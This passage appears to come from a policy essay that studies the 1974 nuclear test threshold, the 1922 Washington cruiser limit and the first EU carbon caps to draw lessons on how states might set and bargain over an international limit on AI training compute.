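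Until the limit took effect, as Kissinger had told Gromyko, there would be "no restrictions at all". A late start can therefore substitute for a higher limit. A laboratory that needs six tests of 500 kilotons can ask for a limit of 500, or it can accept 150 and ask for enough time to carry out the tests first. Either way, it gets the results. The delay only helps if the list of tests is finite and the laboratory can finish it in time, so it doesn't help with designs that nobody has thought of yet.

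The delay also has a drawback for the side that asks for it, because the rival can use the same months to test. American officials may have worried less about this in 1974 because they thought the Soviet Union had already done its most important tests. Lodal had once seen a limit as a way to stop the Soviets from developing small warheads for missiles that carry several. By the time he wrote his first memo, the Soviets probably had such a warhead. He admitted that this was partly guesswork, since the United States had lost track of Soviet warhead research when testing moved underground.

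For a training limit, the equivalent would be a start date after the next generation of models. Developers would then rush to finish their largest training runs before that date, and they would keep the resulting models unless the treaty also covered existing ones. A low limit that starts in two years could restrict a leading state less than a higher limit that starts immediately.

In March 1976, the last month before the limit took effect, the United States carried out a series of high-yield tests, which officials reported in two bands, 200 to 500 kilotons and 500 to 1,000 kilotons. Any test in the upper band was more than three times the limit. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons. He counts at least 13 American tests, but one of these is the Cannikin test in Alaska, which he dates to 1971, so the figure for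 the period is at least 12. These totals do not separate tests before the treaty was signed from those after.

### Exceptions and revisions

The Soviet Union also sought an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. It used nuclear devices for engineering, for instance to put out fires at oil wells, and hoped to dig canals with them. Kissinger objected that an explosion above 150 kilotons could serve as a weapons test whatever its official purpose. In his talks with Gromyko, he estimated that the Soviets had set off only four to six peaceful explosions of that size in the previous three years. He said he would defend the treaty in public but would not complete ratification until the two sides had closed the loophole.

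The Americans and Soviets put the question of peaceful explosions into a separate treaty and negotiated for nearly two more years. In a March 1976 paper, since published by the State Department, American officials noted that the Soviets had recently accepted 150 kilotons for every individual peaceful explosion, which they considered a major concession. The final text allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as each one stayed below 150. The negotiators gave up trying to judge the purpose of an explosion. Any explosion inside a declared weapons test site would count as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere would count as peaceful.

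Both sides also made it harder to lower the limit later. Kissinger had suggested that the treaty mention a possible reduction at its five-year review. Gromyko asked him to delete the words, saying they would plant a kind of mine under the agreement, and Kissinger agreed, though either side could still raise the matter. Gromyko's request was odd because the Soviet government was publicly campaigning for an end to all tests. Two weeks before the summit, according to the State Department's *Telegram 9209 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Brezhnev had said in a televised speech that his country was willing to limit or halt underground testing.

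Soviet leaders may have been sincere in offering a complete ban but wanted a stable limit in the meantime. Lodal, however, thought that Moscow would accept a complete ban only if China joined, which was not going to happen soon, and that it otherwise preferred a partial limit that let it keep testing.

### Testing under the limit

In 1976, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* confirmed that the United States would test at design yields up to 150 kilotons, the most the treaty allowed. Two years earlier, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted that the Soviets would test up to the limit while the Americans stayed cautiously below it.

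The yield of a new device is uncertain until it explodes. If the yield is as likely to be above the design figure as below it, a device designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit about half the time. The two governments had therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. They never defined "slight", and Scowcroft told Stoessel not to commit the United States to a figure. So in practice the limit was a little higher than 150 kilotons. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of a joint measuring exercise, later said that the American test measured in Nevada in 1988 had reached 180 kilotons.

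Neither side could measure the other's tests very accurately. The hard rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried shock waves better than the softer rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger on a seismograph than an American test of the same yield. The treaty provided for an exchange of geological data to correct for this, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Both governments had pledged in 1976 to observe the limit in the meantime.

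American newspapers published leaked accusations of Soviet cheating for years. Between 1976 and early 1985, the United States sent 13 inquiries about suspicious tests, and the Soviet Union sent eight. Ifft reports that experts eventually accepted a British method, which gave lower estimates of Soviet yields than the American one. He still does not know whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit, or how often the Americans did so by accident. The two countries solved most of the measurement problem in the late 1980s, when each let the other measure explosions at its own test site with a cable in a nearby hole. The treaty came into force in December 1990.

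### How much the treaty asked for

On the day he signed the treaty, Nixon said in a speech that it significantly extended the earlier steps to limit tests, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But in both staff memos in March, his own officials had described a test limit as "essentially a cosmetic agreement", with little effect on national security. An NZPA-Reuter report at the time carried the headline *Moscow arms pact limited in scope*. Graves thought Nixon wanted something dramatic with the Soviets to distract from the Watergate scandal.

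The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom developed a general version of this criticism in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had observed that states usually obey their treaties and concluded that punishment matters less than clear rules and help with difficulties. Downs and his colleagues replied that states may obey because most treaties require so little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain from cheating on a deep treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one.

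Much of the evidence from 1974 suggests that the 150-kiloton limit ruled out little that either country still planned to do. Both had largely finished developing their biggest warheads, and the start date gave them time to complete more of the remaining tests. American designers cared more about the accuracy of missiles than about yield. High-yield tests in Nevada were also shaking buildings in Las Vegas, which would have restricted such tests even without a treaty. A limit like this gives neither side much reason to cheat, and the two governments observed it for over 14 years, although the treaty was not in force and they had poor means of checking compliance.

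The limit also allowed a great deal of weapons development. In a modern two-stage warhead, energy from a fission explosion, the primary, compresses and ignites the fusion fuel in the second stage. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, estimated that designers could test the boosting of a primary, in which a little fusion gas strengthens the fission explosion, at yields of around one kiloton or less. An efficient primary for driving a second stage was possible at about 10 kilotons. The 150-kiloton limit therefore did not prevent tests of a new primary, and it allowed partial tests of a large second stage. By 1987 the Reagan administration was resisting demands for much lower limits and defending the testing that existing treaties permitted.

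Ifft, who helped to negotiate the treaty, nevertheless calls 150 kilotons "a real constraint". His strongest evidence is that, before the limit took effect, the Soviet Union conducted an average of more than five larger tests a year and the United States nearly three. These rates somewhat exaggerate the treaty's effect, because both countries hurried to test before the deadline and both had less need for large tests than before. But after March 1976 their official policy was to conduct no tests above the limit. There were accidental and perhaps deliberate breaches, but both countries stopped conducting megaton tests.

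The agencies' requests in 1974 also indicate what they would have done without a limit. The Defense Department and the AEC wanted five tests a year above the limit, for a limited period. The Soviet agencies wanted at least four to six tests a year of 500 kilotons or more, if Timerbaev's rough figures describe an annual allowance, and he mentions no end date. Agencies tend to ask for more than they need, so these are upper estimates. Even so, they suggest that the treaty restricted the Soviet Union more than the United States, and that the Soviet loss was lasting. The later agreement on peaceful explosions supports this view, since it ended a small but active class of Soviet explosions above 150 kilotons.

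The limit also affected later weapons. The laboratories could improve a large warhead and test parts of it at reduced yield, as Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had foreseen, but they could no longer explode the finished device at full yield. Graves's worry about weight applied to these designs. By the 1980s, few of the tests that the agencies had rushed to complete would have helped much with a new one. A limit that constrained designers little in 1976 could therefore constrain them more as they developed new ideas for large weapons.

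These replies weaken the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom but do not refute it. The treaty changed what the two states tested, especially on the Soviet side, but left their main weapons programmes intact. The record of compliance shows that rival governments will observe such a limit without good inspection, but it is poor evidence that they would observe one that stopped the projects they valued most.

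Some members of Congress wanted a much lower limit. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also stayed below that limit and allowed monitoring stations on its soil. Negotiators from the two chambers later dropped the measure, and the House passed it again in May 1987. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the weapons laboratories had helped lead the opposition to new limits on testing. A senior Los Alamos official had told Congress in 1985 that a complete ban would prevent work on warheads that could penetrate the earth or destroy mobile missiles with microwaves. The 150-kiloton limit allowed work on both.

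## The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers, 1922

The 150-kiloton limit allowed most of what both sides planned. The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers, set in 1922, also allowed almost everything the parties planned, but within a few years they had changed their plans to match it.

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington from November 1921 to February 1922 to end a race to build battleships. Their treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), named the battleships and battlecruisers that each navy could keep. It capped the total tonnage of these ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also capped each navy's total carrier tonnage. The treaty set no total for cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that scouted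 for the battle fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping. Instead, no warship other than a battleship, battlecruiser or carrier could displace more than 10,000 tons, and no new one could carry a gun above 8 inches in calibre.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had wanted to cap the totals for smaller ships too. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, resisted this, arguing that Britain's need for cruisers depended on its colonies and trade, whatever other navies had. France took much the same view. Britain also tried to abolish submarines. When that failed, its delegates refused any limit on the number of ships, including cruisers, that they could use against submarines, according to a 1922 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand.

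### Where the figures came from

*The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, gives the usual explanation that the negotiators set the limit just above Britain's largest cruisers, the Hawkins class. An encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, adds that Britain proposed the figures to keep those ships. According to Hall, the first of them displaced 9,750 tons and carried seven 7.5-inch guns. The limit therefore gave Britain headroom of about 3% in tonnage and 7% in calibre.

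The figures closely fit the Hawkins class, but that doesn't prove the motive. The treaty gives no reason for either figure. Neither does Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum*, a newspaper report of 3 January 1922 that has both figures in its headline but is mostly about aircraft carriers. The other navies' plans are a better test, because if several of them included the same figures, the Hawkins class can't be the whole explanation.

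The naval historian Norman Friedman describes many of these plans in *British Cruisers*, which a contributor to the forum thread *AHC/WI* quotes at length. The US Navy's design drawings are in Shipscribe's catalogue *Cruiser Preliminary Design Drawings*.

| Navy | Ship or plan before the treaty | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Hawkins class | 9,750 | seven 7.5-inch |
| United States | drawings of October 1919 | 10,000 | seven or eight 8-inch |
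| United States | drawings of January to March 1921 | 8,250 to 12,000 | six or eight 8-inch |
| Japan | Furutaka class, four ships announced | over 7,000 | unknown abroad |
| France | one admiral's recommendation | 10,000 | 7-inch or 8-inch |

In 1920 the General Board, the committee of admirals that advised the US Navy on shipbuilding, asked for thirty 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. An American admiral had told Frederic Dreyer, a British gunnery officer, that nothing smaller could carry enough fuel to be much use in the Pacific. A 10,000-ton limit therefore suited the Americans about as well as it did Britain. The 8-inch gun limit matched the American plans more closely than it matched Britain's Hawkins class, which had 7.5-inch guns.

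Shipscribe lists American drawings from 1925 for ships of 11,410 tons that the navy meant to build under the treaty. These ships probably met the 10,000-ton limit, because the treaty counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. Naval Gazing explains that the Americans had objected to counting fuel, since their ships had to carry more of it to cross the Pacific. A Hawkins-class ship weighed about 9,800 tons by the treaty's measure and more than 12,000 fully loaded. The definition let the Americans build heavier ships without raising the limit, and a government could gain room in a training treaty in the same way, by having some of its computation left out of the count.

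The common account is therefore probably right that the limit protected the Hawkins class, but it leaves out the Americans. The two figures let Britain keep its newest cruisers and let the United States build the ones its admirals wanted. They ruled out very little, mainly a 15,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns for which the British naval staff had requested estimates. The designers thought it would come to about 19,000 tons.

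### How the maximum became the standard

At the end of the First World War, most cruisers displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. By 1926, according to Hall, the British Empire had 11 ships of 10,000 tons under construction, Japan had six and the United States two. The three had authorised or projected another 12 between them. France had begun its first pair, the Duquesne class, and Italy had begun its own, the Trento class. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* (2020) calls the result a competition in "treaty cruisers", ships of the maximum size with several 8-inch guns.

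Britain's version was the County class, which eventually had 13 ships with eight 8-inch guns each. The first American ones, the two ships of the Pensacola class, carried ten such guns and displaced only 9,100 tons, well under the limit. But *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) lists Italy's Trento and Zara classes among the ships that broke the treaty limits, and the Zaras displaced more than 11,000 tons. Naval Gazing considers Japan's Mogami class of the 1930s probably the worst offender. It estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by reporting a false draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, but that anything more would become obvious.

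The 10,000-ton limit, which forced no navy to build smaller ships, led navies to build larger ones, probably because of the way cruisers fight. Dreyer thought that no cruiser with 6-inch guns could effectively fight one with 8-inch guns. A navy that built 7,000-ton ships after 1922 had to expect to meet 10,000-ton ones, because the treaty allowed them. Before the treaty, building a 10,000-ton cruiser was also risky, since a rival could answer with a 12,000-ton ship and make it second-rate. Under the limit, a 10,000-ton cruiser would remain a match for any cruiser that a rival could legally build, so it was a safer way to spend the money.

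Two other features of the treaty also encouraged navies to build large cruisers. It set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, so larger ships cost a navy more money but did not use up an allowance. It also stopped most battleship construction for ten years. As Hall points out, an American challenge to British sea power then had to come from smaller ships, mainly cruisers.

A critic in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) called the dimensions of the new ships arbitrary. He argued that the ships were no better than 6-inch cruisers as scouts and worse at defending a battle fleet from torpedo attack, and saw them essentially as ships for destroying other cruisers that preyed on trade. If he was right, much of the reason to own a treaty cruiser was that other navies had them.

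### Why Britain wanted a lower limit

Britain suffered most from the larger size because it wanted the most ships. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, calculated that it needed at least 45 cruisers to protect trade. About 12 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, which left one for every 2,500 miles or so of Britain's 80,000 miles of trade routes. Including cruisers for the battle fleet, it wanted at least 70. Hall doubts that the danger justified so many, since destroyers were the ships to counter the submarines that had nearly starved Britain in the war, but the Admiralty planned on that basis.

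A higher limit costs more for a navy with more ships. Before the conference, Dreyer had preferred a cruiser of 7,500 tons with four 8-inch guns. Building to 10,000 tons instead would add 175,000 tons to a British fleet of 70 cruisers, nearly three times the 62,500 tons it would add to a fleet of 25, the number of large cruisers that the American admiral Hilary Jones later hoped to have.

In December 1926, less than five years after the treaty, a senior British admiral, Ernle Chatfield, proposed international talks on smaller cruisers and on a ratio for those with 8-inch guns. Britain took this position to the 1927 Geneva conference with the United States and Japan, asking for a strict limit on 8-inch cruisers and a separate class for smaller ones, of which it wanted many. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, puts the British claim at 70 to 75 cruisers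 totalling 600,000 tons, twice what the General Board had recommended for either country.

The Americans refused. They had few overseas bases, so small cruisers with a short range were of little use to them. They were also behind in building the large cruisers that the existing rules allowed. By Braisted's count, the British Empire had 13 under construction, while the United States had begun only two of the eight that Congress had authorised in 1924. Jones saw a strict limit at that point as an attempt to keep the American navy inferior. The conference failed, and by February 1929 the United States had built, begun or authorised 23 cruisers with 8-inch guns.

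The powers reached a compromise in London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on NavWeaps, divides cruisers by gun size and sets a total for each group.

| Country | Maximum number of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | Their total tonnage | Total tonnage of cruisers with smaller guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
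| British Commonwealth | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 |

Britain got a third more tonnage than the United States for the smaller-gunned cruisers it wanted. But its two cruiser allowances added up to 339,000 tons, little more than half of what it had claimed at Geneva. It had secured a limit on how many large cruisers its rivals could have, but the maximum for a single cruiser was still 10,000 tons.

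The 1930 agreement also covered the four remaining ships of the Hawkins class. The minister responsible for the navy told Parliament that two of them would reach the normal age for replacement in 1934 and 1935 (Hansard, 1930). The treaty let Britain dispose of the other two in 1936, ahead of the usual schedule, and the Foreign Office expected new ships with 6-inch guns to replace them. If Britain had accepted the 10,000-ton limit in 1922 to save these ships, eight years later it was arranging to scrap them, and by then the limit had already led to dozens of foreign cruisers as large.

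In February 1936 Papers Past's *Smaller Cruisers*, a press report from another naval conference, said the powers had apparently agreed to limit cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6-inch guns, which might save Britain £300,000 a ship. It also said the Admiralty had always maintained that 10,000 tons was excessive. Some Admiralty officers had argued this, but before the Washington conference Admiralty staff had also asked for designs of that size and larger.

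### Whether navies would have built them anyway

Britain had built 10,000-ton cruisers before the treaty, and the General Board wanted thirty. Friedman concludes that cruisers were clearly tending towards that size before the conference met. On this view, the negotiators formalized an existing trend.

But governments often do not pay for the ships their admirals want. In 1915 American designers drew 31 versions of a scout cruiser, most of them above 10,000 tons and some as large as 32,000. The navy then built the Omaha class, at 7,050 tons. The General Board's request for thirty large cruisers also failed, as did a reduced plan for five in 1921. Congress did not authorise the first eight until 1924, when the treaty had made 10,000 tons the recognised maximum. The treaty's effect is clearer in Japan, where the cruisers announced before the conference were of little more than 7,000 tons but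 six were being built at the limit by 1926. Japan might have built ships this large without a treaty if the Americans had built theirs, but the Americans had not yet paid for any.

French thinking is evidence for both sides. Admiral Grasset wanted 10,000-ton cruisers before the Washington conference, but he wanted them because the Treaty of Versailles limited German ships to 10,000 tons and he thought France should have something slightly better. An earlier limit had become a target for a country it did not bind.

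Without the Washington limit, some cruisers would probably have been even larger. Battleships had grown from around 10,000 tons to 41,200 in less than twenty years, and British designers thought that a faster successor to the Hawkins class would need about 12,500 tons. But the treaty probably also led navies to enlarge smaller designs towards the maximum. It is impossible to say how much of the building boom the treaty caused, because it also freed money and shipyards that the battleship race would have used.

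This matters for the worked example, which assumed that a limit above both states' plans changes nothing. Suppose the limit is at the leader's plan of 3 × 10^27 FLOP and the follower, which had planned 5 × 10^26, decides to train at the limit too. With a=3, b=1 and r=1, the leader loses 0.78 compared with what it originally expected, half of what it would lose under a limit at the follower's plan. The effect depends on whether the follower is able to train at the limit. Every major navy could build a 10,000-ton cruiser, which was two to three times the usual size, but a training run six times the size the follower planned might need chips that it can't get.

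A government can tell from its current plans which limit would spare its next project, but not what it will want once others have built up to that limit and have projects of their own to protect. Before proposing a number, it should therefore work out how it would fare if every party used the full allowance. Dreyer had made roughly this calculation for Britain before the Washington conference. He preferred 7,500 tons because he worried that matching the largest foreign designs would push other navies to build larger ones, and that Britain could not then afford enough ships.

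## National carbon caps in the European Union, 2005 to 2007

Slack can be measured more directly in the European Union's first carbon caps than in the test-ban and cruiser limits, where historians have to infer it from plans and memoirs. Each government proposed a cap based on a forecast of its own industry's emissions, and independent verifiers later checked what the industry emitted.

The caps were part of the EU's emissions trading system, which started on 1 January 2005 and covered about 11,400 power stations and factories in 25 countries. Each plant had to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted, or pay a €40 penalty for each one missing. A plant with spare allowances could sell them to any other plant in the system. The first phase ran until the end of 2007 as a trial for the second, from 2008 to 2012, when most member states had to meet targets under the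 Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997.

Each government wrote a national allocation plan, which set a total for the country and a share for each plant, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed it. Each state therefore had its own cap, whereas the parties to a training limit share one. In the worked example, a follower that asks for headroom also gives the leader more room, which is a reason not to ask. A government that won extra allowances in 2005 did not raise any other country's cap, and its plants could sell the allowances they didn't need. Governments thus had more reason to ask for too much than they would have had under a common limit.

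### Why the forecasts ran high

Governments had less than six months to prepare their first plans. Most had good national statistics on carbon dioxide, compiled from fuel use, but no figures for individual plants. Convery, Ellerman and De Perthuis (2008), in *The European Carbon Market in Action*, call this lack of plant data perhaps the biggest problem the governments faced. Governments had to ask the companies for the figures, and the companies' free allowances would depend on their answers.

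*Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) describes the collection of emissions data as largely voluntary and very rushed. A company that was unsure of its past emissions had a reason to report the higher figure. There was some check on this, because officials compared the reports with other information and companies did not want competitors to get away with inflated claims. But nobody had independently verified emissions from before 2005, so the remaining bias is unknown. The rules also varied between countries. Most governments averaged emissions over two to six recent years, but the British government sometimes let plants leave out their lowest year.

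The governments then had to forecast emissions for 2005 to 2007, and they had their own reasons to be generous. They tried to give manufacturers all the allowances they were likely to need, because they compete with firms outside the EU. Any shortage went to power stations, which don't face that competition. *Echanges de quotas en période d'essai du marché européen du CO2* (Trotignon and Delbosc, 2008) reports that many eastern European governments saw tight caps as a threat to economic growth.

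The cuts governments intended were also small, so a modest forecasting error, even an honest one, could cancel them. If a government wants a 2% cut but its forecast is 4% too high, it issues about 2% more allowances than its plants would have used without a cap.

### What the Commission cut

The Commission demanded cuts in 14 of the 25 plans. The cuts totalled more than 290 million allowances over the three years, about 4% of what governments had proposed, according to Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading* (2005), which reproduces the Commission's announcement. Poland had to give up 141.3 million, or 16.5% of its proposal (European Commission, 2005), and Italy agreed to give up 23 million a year (European Commission, May 2005). Together, the two countries accounted for about 70% of the total.

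Both proposals exceeded the countries' later emissions. Poland had asked for about 285 million allowances a year, 1.4 times what its plants needed to cover their 2005 emissions of about 205 million tonnes. Italy had asked for about 255 million a year, 1.13 times its 2005 emissions. After the Commission's cut, Italian plants were short of allowances.

The Commission could also reject a forecast that turned out to be reasonable. In November 2004 the United Kingdom asked to raise its approved total from 736 million tonnes to 756 million, or 252 million a year, and the Commission refused, as The Engineer reported in *EU rejects new UK emissions plan*. British plants emitted 242 million tonnes in 2005 and 251 million in 2006, according to Mondo Visione's *EU emissions trading* (2007). In 2004 the Commission must have found it hard to tell a government correcting its forecast from one trying to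 get more for its industry.

### What the plants emitted

The Commission published the first verified figures in May 2006. Using these figures with updates to October, Ellerman and Buchner counted 2,087.9 million allowances issued to plants for 2005 and 2,006.6 million tonnes of emissions. That left a surplus of 81.3 million allowances, or 3.9%. Governments had also set aside allowances for new plants and auctions, and including one year's share of these raised the surplus to about 8%.

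| Country | Emissions, 2005 (million tonnes) | Allowances issued to plants, 2005 (millions) | Surplus or deficit (millions) | As a share of allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 205.4 | 235.6 | +30.1 | +12.8% |
| Germany | 474.0 | 495.0 | +20.9 | +4.2% |
| France | 131.3 | 150.4 | +19.1 | +12.7% |
| Czech Republic | 82.5 | 96.9 | +14.5 | +14.9% |
| Lithuania | 6.6 | 13.5 | +6.9 | +51.1% |
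| Italy | 225.3 | 215.8 | −9.5 | −4.4% |
| Spain | 182.9 | 172.1 | −10.8 | −6.3% |
| United Kingdom | 242.5 | 206.0 | −36.4 | −17.7% |

Ellerman and Trotignon (2009), in *Cross Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, counted 6,523 million allowances authorised for the whole phase, of which plants used 6,145 million. The other 378 million, almost 6% of the total, expired worthless. Counting reserves, only the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain and Slovenia had fewer allowances than emissions over the three years. If the Commission had accepted every original proposal and emissions had been the same, the surplus would have been about 670 million, so its review cut the surplus by a little over two-fifths.

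Traders had not expected a surplus. The price of an allowance rose from about €5 in January 2005 to around €30, according to The Independent's *Carbon trading chaos as Brussels gets numbers wrong* (2006). It closed at €29.20 on Monday 24 April 2006. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allowances permitted, and France and part of Belgium followed with similar news. By Friday the price was €13.35. Plants could not carry spare allowances into the second phase, so the price kept falling as the first phase ran out, and it ended 2007 at two cents.

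Traders had known the total number of allowances since mid-2005 but had lacked a reliable figure for emissions, so they thought the cap was binding when it was not. Outsiders could make the same mistake about a training limit if they knew the limit but not the size of the runs below it.

### Inflated caps or real cuts

Many people blamed governments for the surplus. Barbara Helferich, a Commission spokeswoman, thought it "more likely that we have miscalculated the amount actually needed" than that industry had cut its pollution (BioEd Online, *Europe fails carbon limits*). Matthias Duwe of the Climate Action Network, a campaign group, said governments had abused the scheme under pressure from polluting industries (Thomas, *Pollution permits surplus raises questions about EU emissions scheme*, 2006).

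Ellerman and Buchner replied that a surplus alone doesn't prove over-allocation. A plant may have spare allowances because it cut its emissions in order to sell allowances, or because its sales were poor that year. They proposed using the term only when a government issues allowances for more emissions than its plants would have produced without the scheme.

One test of whether a government's cap was generous compares plants within the country. If the cap was reasonable and the government's errors were random, some plants should have too many allowances and others too few. If nearly every plant has too many, the cap was probably generous. The test divides the country's net surplus by the total surplus at plants that had one. Belgian plants with spare allowances had 12.9 million between them, but other Belgian plants were short by 10.0 million. The net surplus was 3.0 million, so the ratio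 was 0.23. In Poland the ratio was 0.98, because hardly any plants were short.

Countries with ratios above 0.6 had issued 29% of all allowances, and their combined surplus was about 100 million. Ellerman and Buchner took this as the most that over-allocation could have contributed in 2005. About a fifth of that surplus came from Denmark and Finland, but their 2006 emissions suggest that it shouldn't be counted as over-allocation. Danish emissions rose by 29% that year, to slightly more than Denmark's average annual allocation, and Finnish emissions rose by 35%, to just below Finland's. Rainfall is a likely reason, since northern Europe burns more fuel when its hydroelectric reservoirs are low. Emissions in Poland, Lithuania and the Czech Republic stayed far below their caps in both years, which is much better evidence of inflated forecasts.

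Ellerman and Buchner then estimated how much plants had cut their emissions. They started from the roughly 2,078 million tonnes that companies had reported for the years around 2002. Output had been growing by about 2% a year and the economy was becoming slightly less carbon-intensive, so they assumed that emissions would otherwise have grown by 1% to 2% a year. That gives 2,140 to 2,210 million tonnes for 2005, 130 to 200 million more than the plants emitted.

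This estimate depends on the same company reports that governments used to set the caps. If companies overstated their past emissions, they received more allowances and their later emissions looked like a reduction. Each 1% of overstatement takes about 21 million tonnes off the estimated cut. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that the cut would disappear entirely if the reports were 5% too high in the 15 older member states and 12% too high in the eight eastern ones. They thought this much bias unlikely but could not rule it out, and concluded that the true cut was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes. If it was at least 50 million, more than half of the 81 million surplus came from real reductions.

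Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009) gave a later, less favourable estimate in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*. They used a statistical model of historical industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted without the scheme. They found cuts of 107 million tonnes over the three years, or about 36 million a year, but also 119 million tonnes of inflated emissions, so the total was slightly higher than it would have been without the scheme. They attribute the inflation to over-allocation and possibly to uncertainty about how governments would share out future allowances. A company that expected its next allocation to depend on its current emissions had a reason to keep them high.

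Both studies find some over-allocation and some real cuts, and they disagree mainly about the cuts. The forecasts were clearly too high in several eastern countries. For the EU as a whole, nobody can say exactly how much of the surplus came from bad forecasts, because there are no verified emissions data from before 2005.

### One formula for 2008 to 2012

Governments proposed generous caps again for the second phase. *An early assessment of national allocation plans for phase 2* compares 18 of the plans and finds that their caps were on average only about 3% below those of the first phase. The newer member states proposed caps over 20% above their projected emissions. The Czech ministries drafted a cap of almost 102 million tonnes a year, although Czech plants had emitted 82.5 million in 2005, according to the campaign network CAN Europe (2007).

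This time the Commission had verified figures, and it used them in place of the governments' forecasts. The European Commission's *Assessment of national allocation plans* (2006) gives one formula for every country:

maximum cap = verified 2005 emissions × growth factor × carbon-intensity factor + emissions of newly included plants

The growth factor is the expected growth of the economy from 2005 to 2010, and the carbon-intensity factor is the expected change in emissions per unit of output. Suppose a country's plants emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005, its economy was expected to grow by 20%, and its carbon intensity was expected to fall by 15%. Its cap could be at most 100 × 1.20 × 0.85 = 102 million tonnes a year. The Commission took both trends from its own projections and assumed that carbon intensity would fall by an extra 0.5% a year. It cut the cap further if a government was behind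 on its Kyoto target and could not show how it would catch up.

A government could still argue that 2005 had been an exceptional year, as Denmark might have done, but it had to justify a correction. The 2005 figures were already on record when the Commission announced the formula in November 2006, so no one could inflate them in response. If the Commission had announced the base year in advance, companies would have had a reason to emit more that year. AI developers would have a similar reason to train unusually large models if they knew that a treaty would base their allowance on next year's training runs.

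Convery and colleagues report that the Commission went on to cut 23 plans by a total of 242 million allowances a year, compared with cuts of about 97 million a year in the first phase. It cut the last plan, Bulgaria's, by 37.4%, which left an EU-wide cap of 2.08 billion allowances a year (European Commission, *Emissions trading*, 2007).

The formula removed the governments' bias, but the Commission still had to predict growth, and it did so before the financial crisis. *EU Emissions Trading*, a study of 2005 to 2011, finds that the cap was binding only in 2008. Such a formula would be much less reliable for AI training. Industrial emissions were changing by 1% or 2% a year, whereas the computation used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. If a formula assumed fivefold growth and the true rate was fourfold, the limit would be 56% too high after two years.

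Germany had tried another remedy in its first-phase plan, which allowed it to take back allowances from any plant that emitted less than 60% of its allocation. The Commission opposed all such adjustments, arguing that nobody could reliably tell whether a plant's emissions were low because of a bad forecast or because the owner had invested in reducing them. Germany challenged the Commission in court and won in November 2007, and it withdrew about 70 million allowances.

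### The challenge by Poland and Estonia

Several eastern European states also sued over the formula, arguing that the Commission's model took too little account of their circumstances. In March 2007 the Commission told Poland to issue 26.7% fewer allowances than it had proposed, and Poland sued in May. In *Case T-183/07* (2009), the Court of First Instance of the European Communities annulled the Commission's decision. The judges held that, under the emissions trading directive, each state decides its own total and the Commission has only a very restricted power of review. The Commission had exceeded that power by rejecting the plan because it doubted Poland's data, according to a summary by Climate Change Laws of the World (*Republic of Poland v Commission of the European Communities*, 2009). Estonia won a similar case, and the European Court of Justice (2012) upheld both rulings.

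The Commission lost because the member states had never given it the power to replace their numbers with its own. The judges did not find that Poland's forecast was right. States that wanted to calculate a training limit by formula would have to agree on the formula in the treaty, when each could estimate how the formula would affect it.

Poland did not get the full benefit of its court victory. In April 2010, while the Commission's appeal was still pending, Poland submitted a new plan that followed the method used for all the other member states, and the Commission raised no objections, EUbusiness reported.

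## How two states could settle on one number

The European Commission could propose a cap for Poland but had no power to impose one. No institution has even the role of proposing a limit to the United States and China, so the two governments would have to reach a number by bargaining.

In the worked example, the leader's ideal limit is 3 × 10^27 FLOP and the follower's is 5 × 10^26. Suppose that any deal is worth g units more to a state than a race, minus one unit for every order of magnitude between the agreed limit and the state's ideal. A state with g = 0.6 would accept a limit up to 0.6 orders of magnitude from its ideal, which is a factor of about four. The limit at that distance is its reservation point, the worst terms it would accept rather than have no agreement.

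In the original example, both states carried out their plans if there was no treaty. With the first set of weights, the leader gained nothing from any limit, so its g was zero and it would have rejected every number below its own plan. A leader will compromise only if it expects a worse outcome without a deal, such as a race in which both states keep raising their plans.

### Splitting the gains

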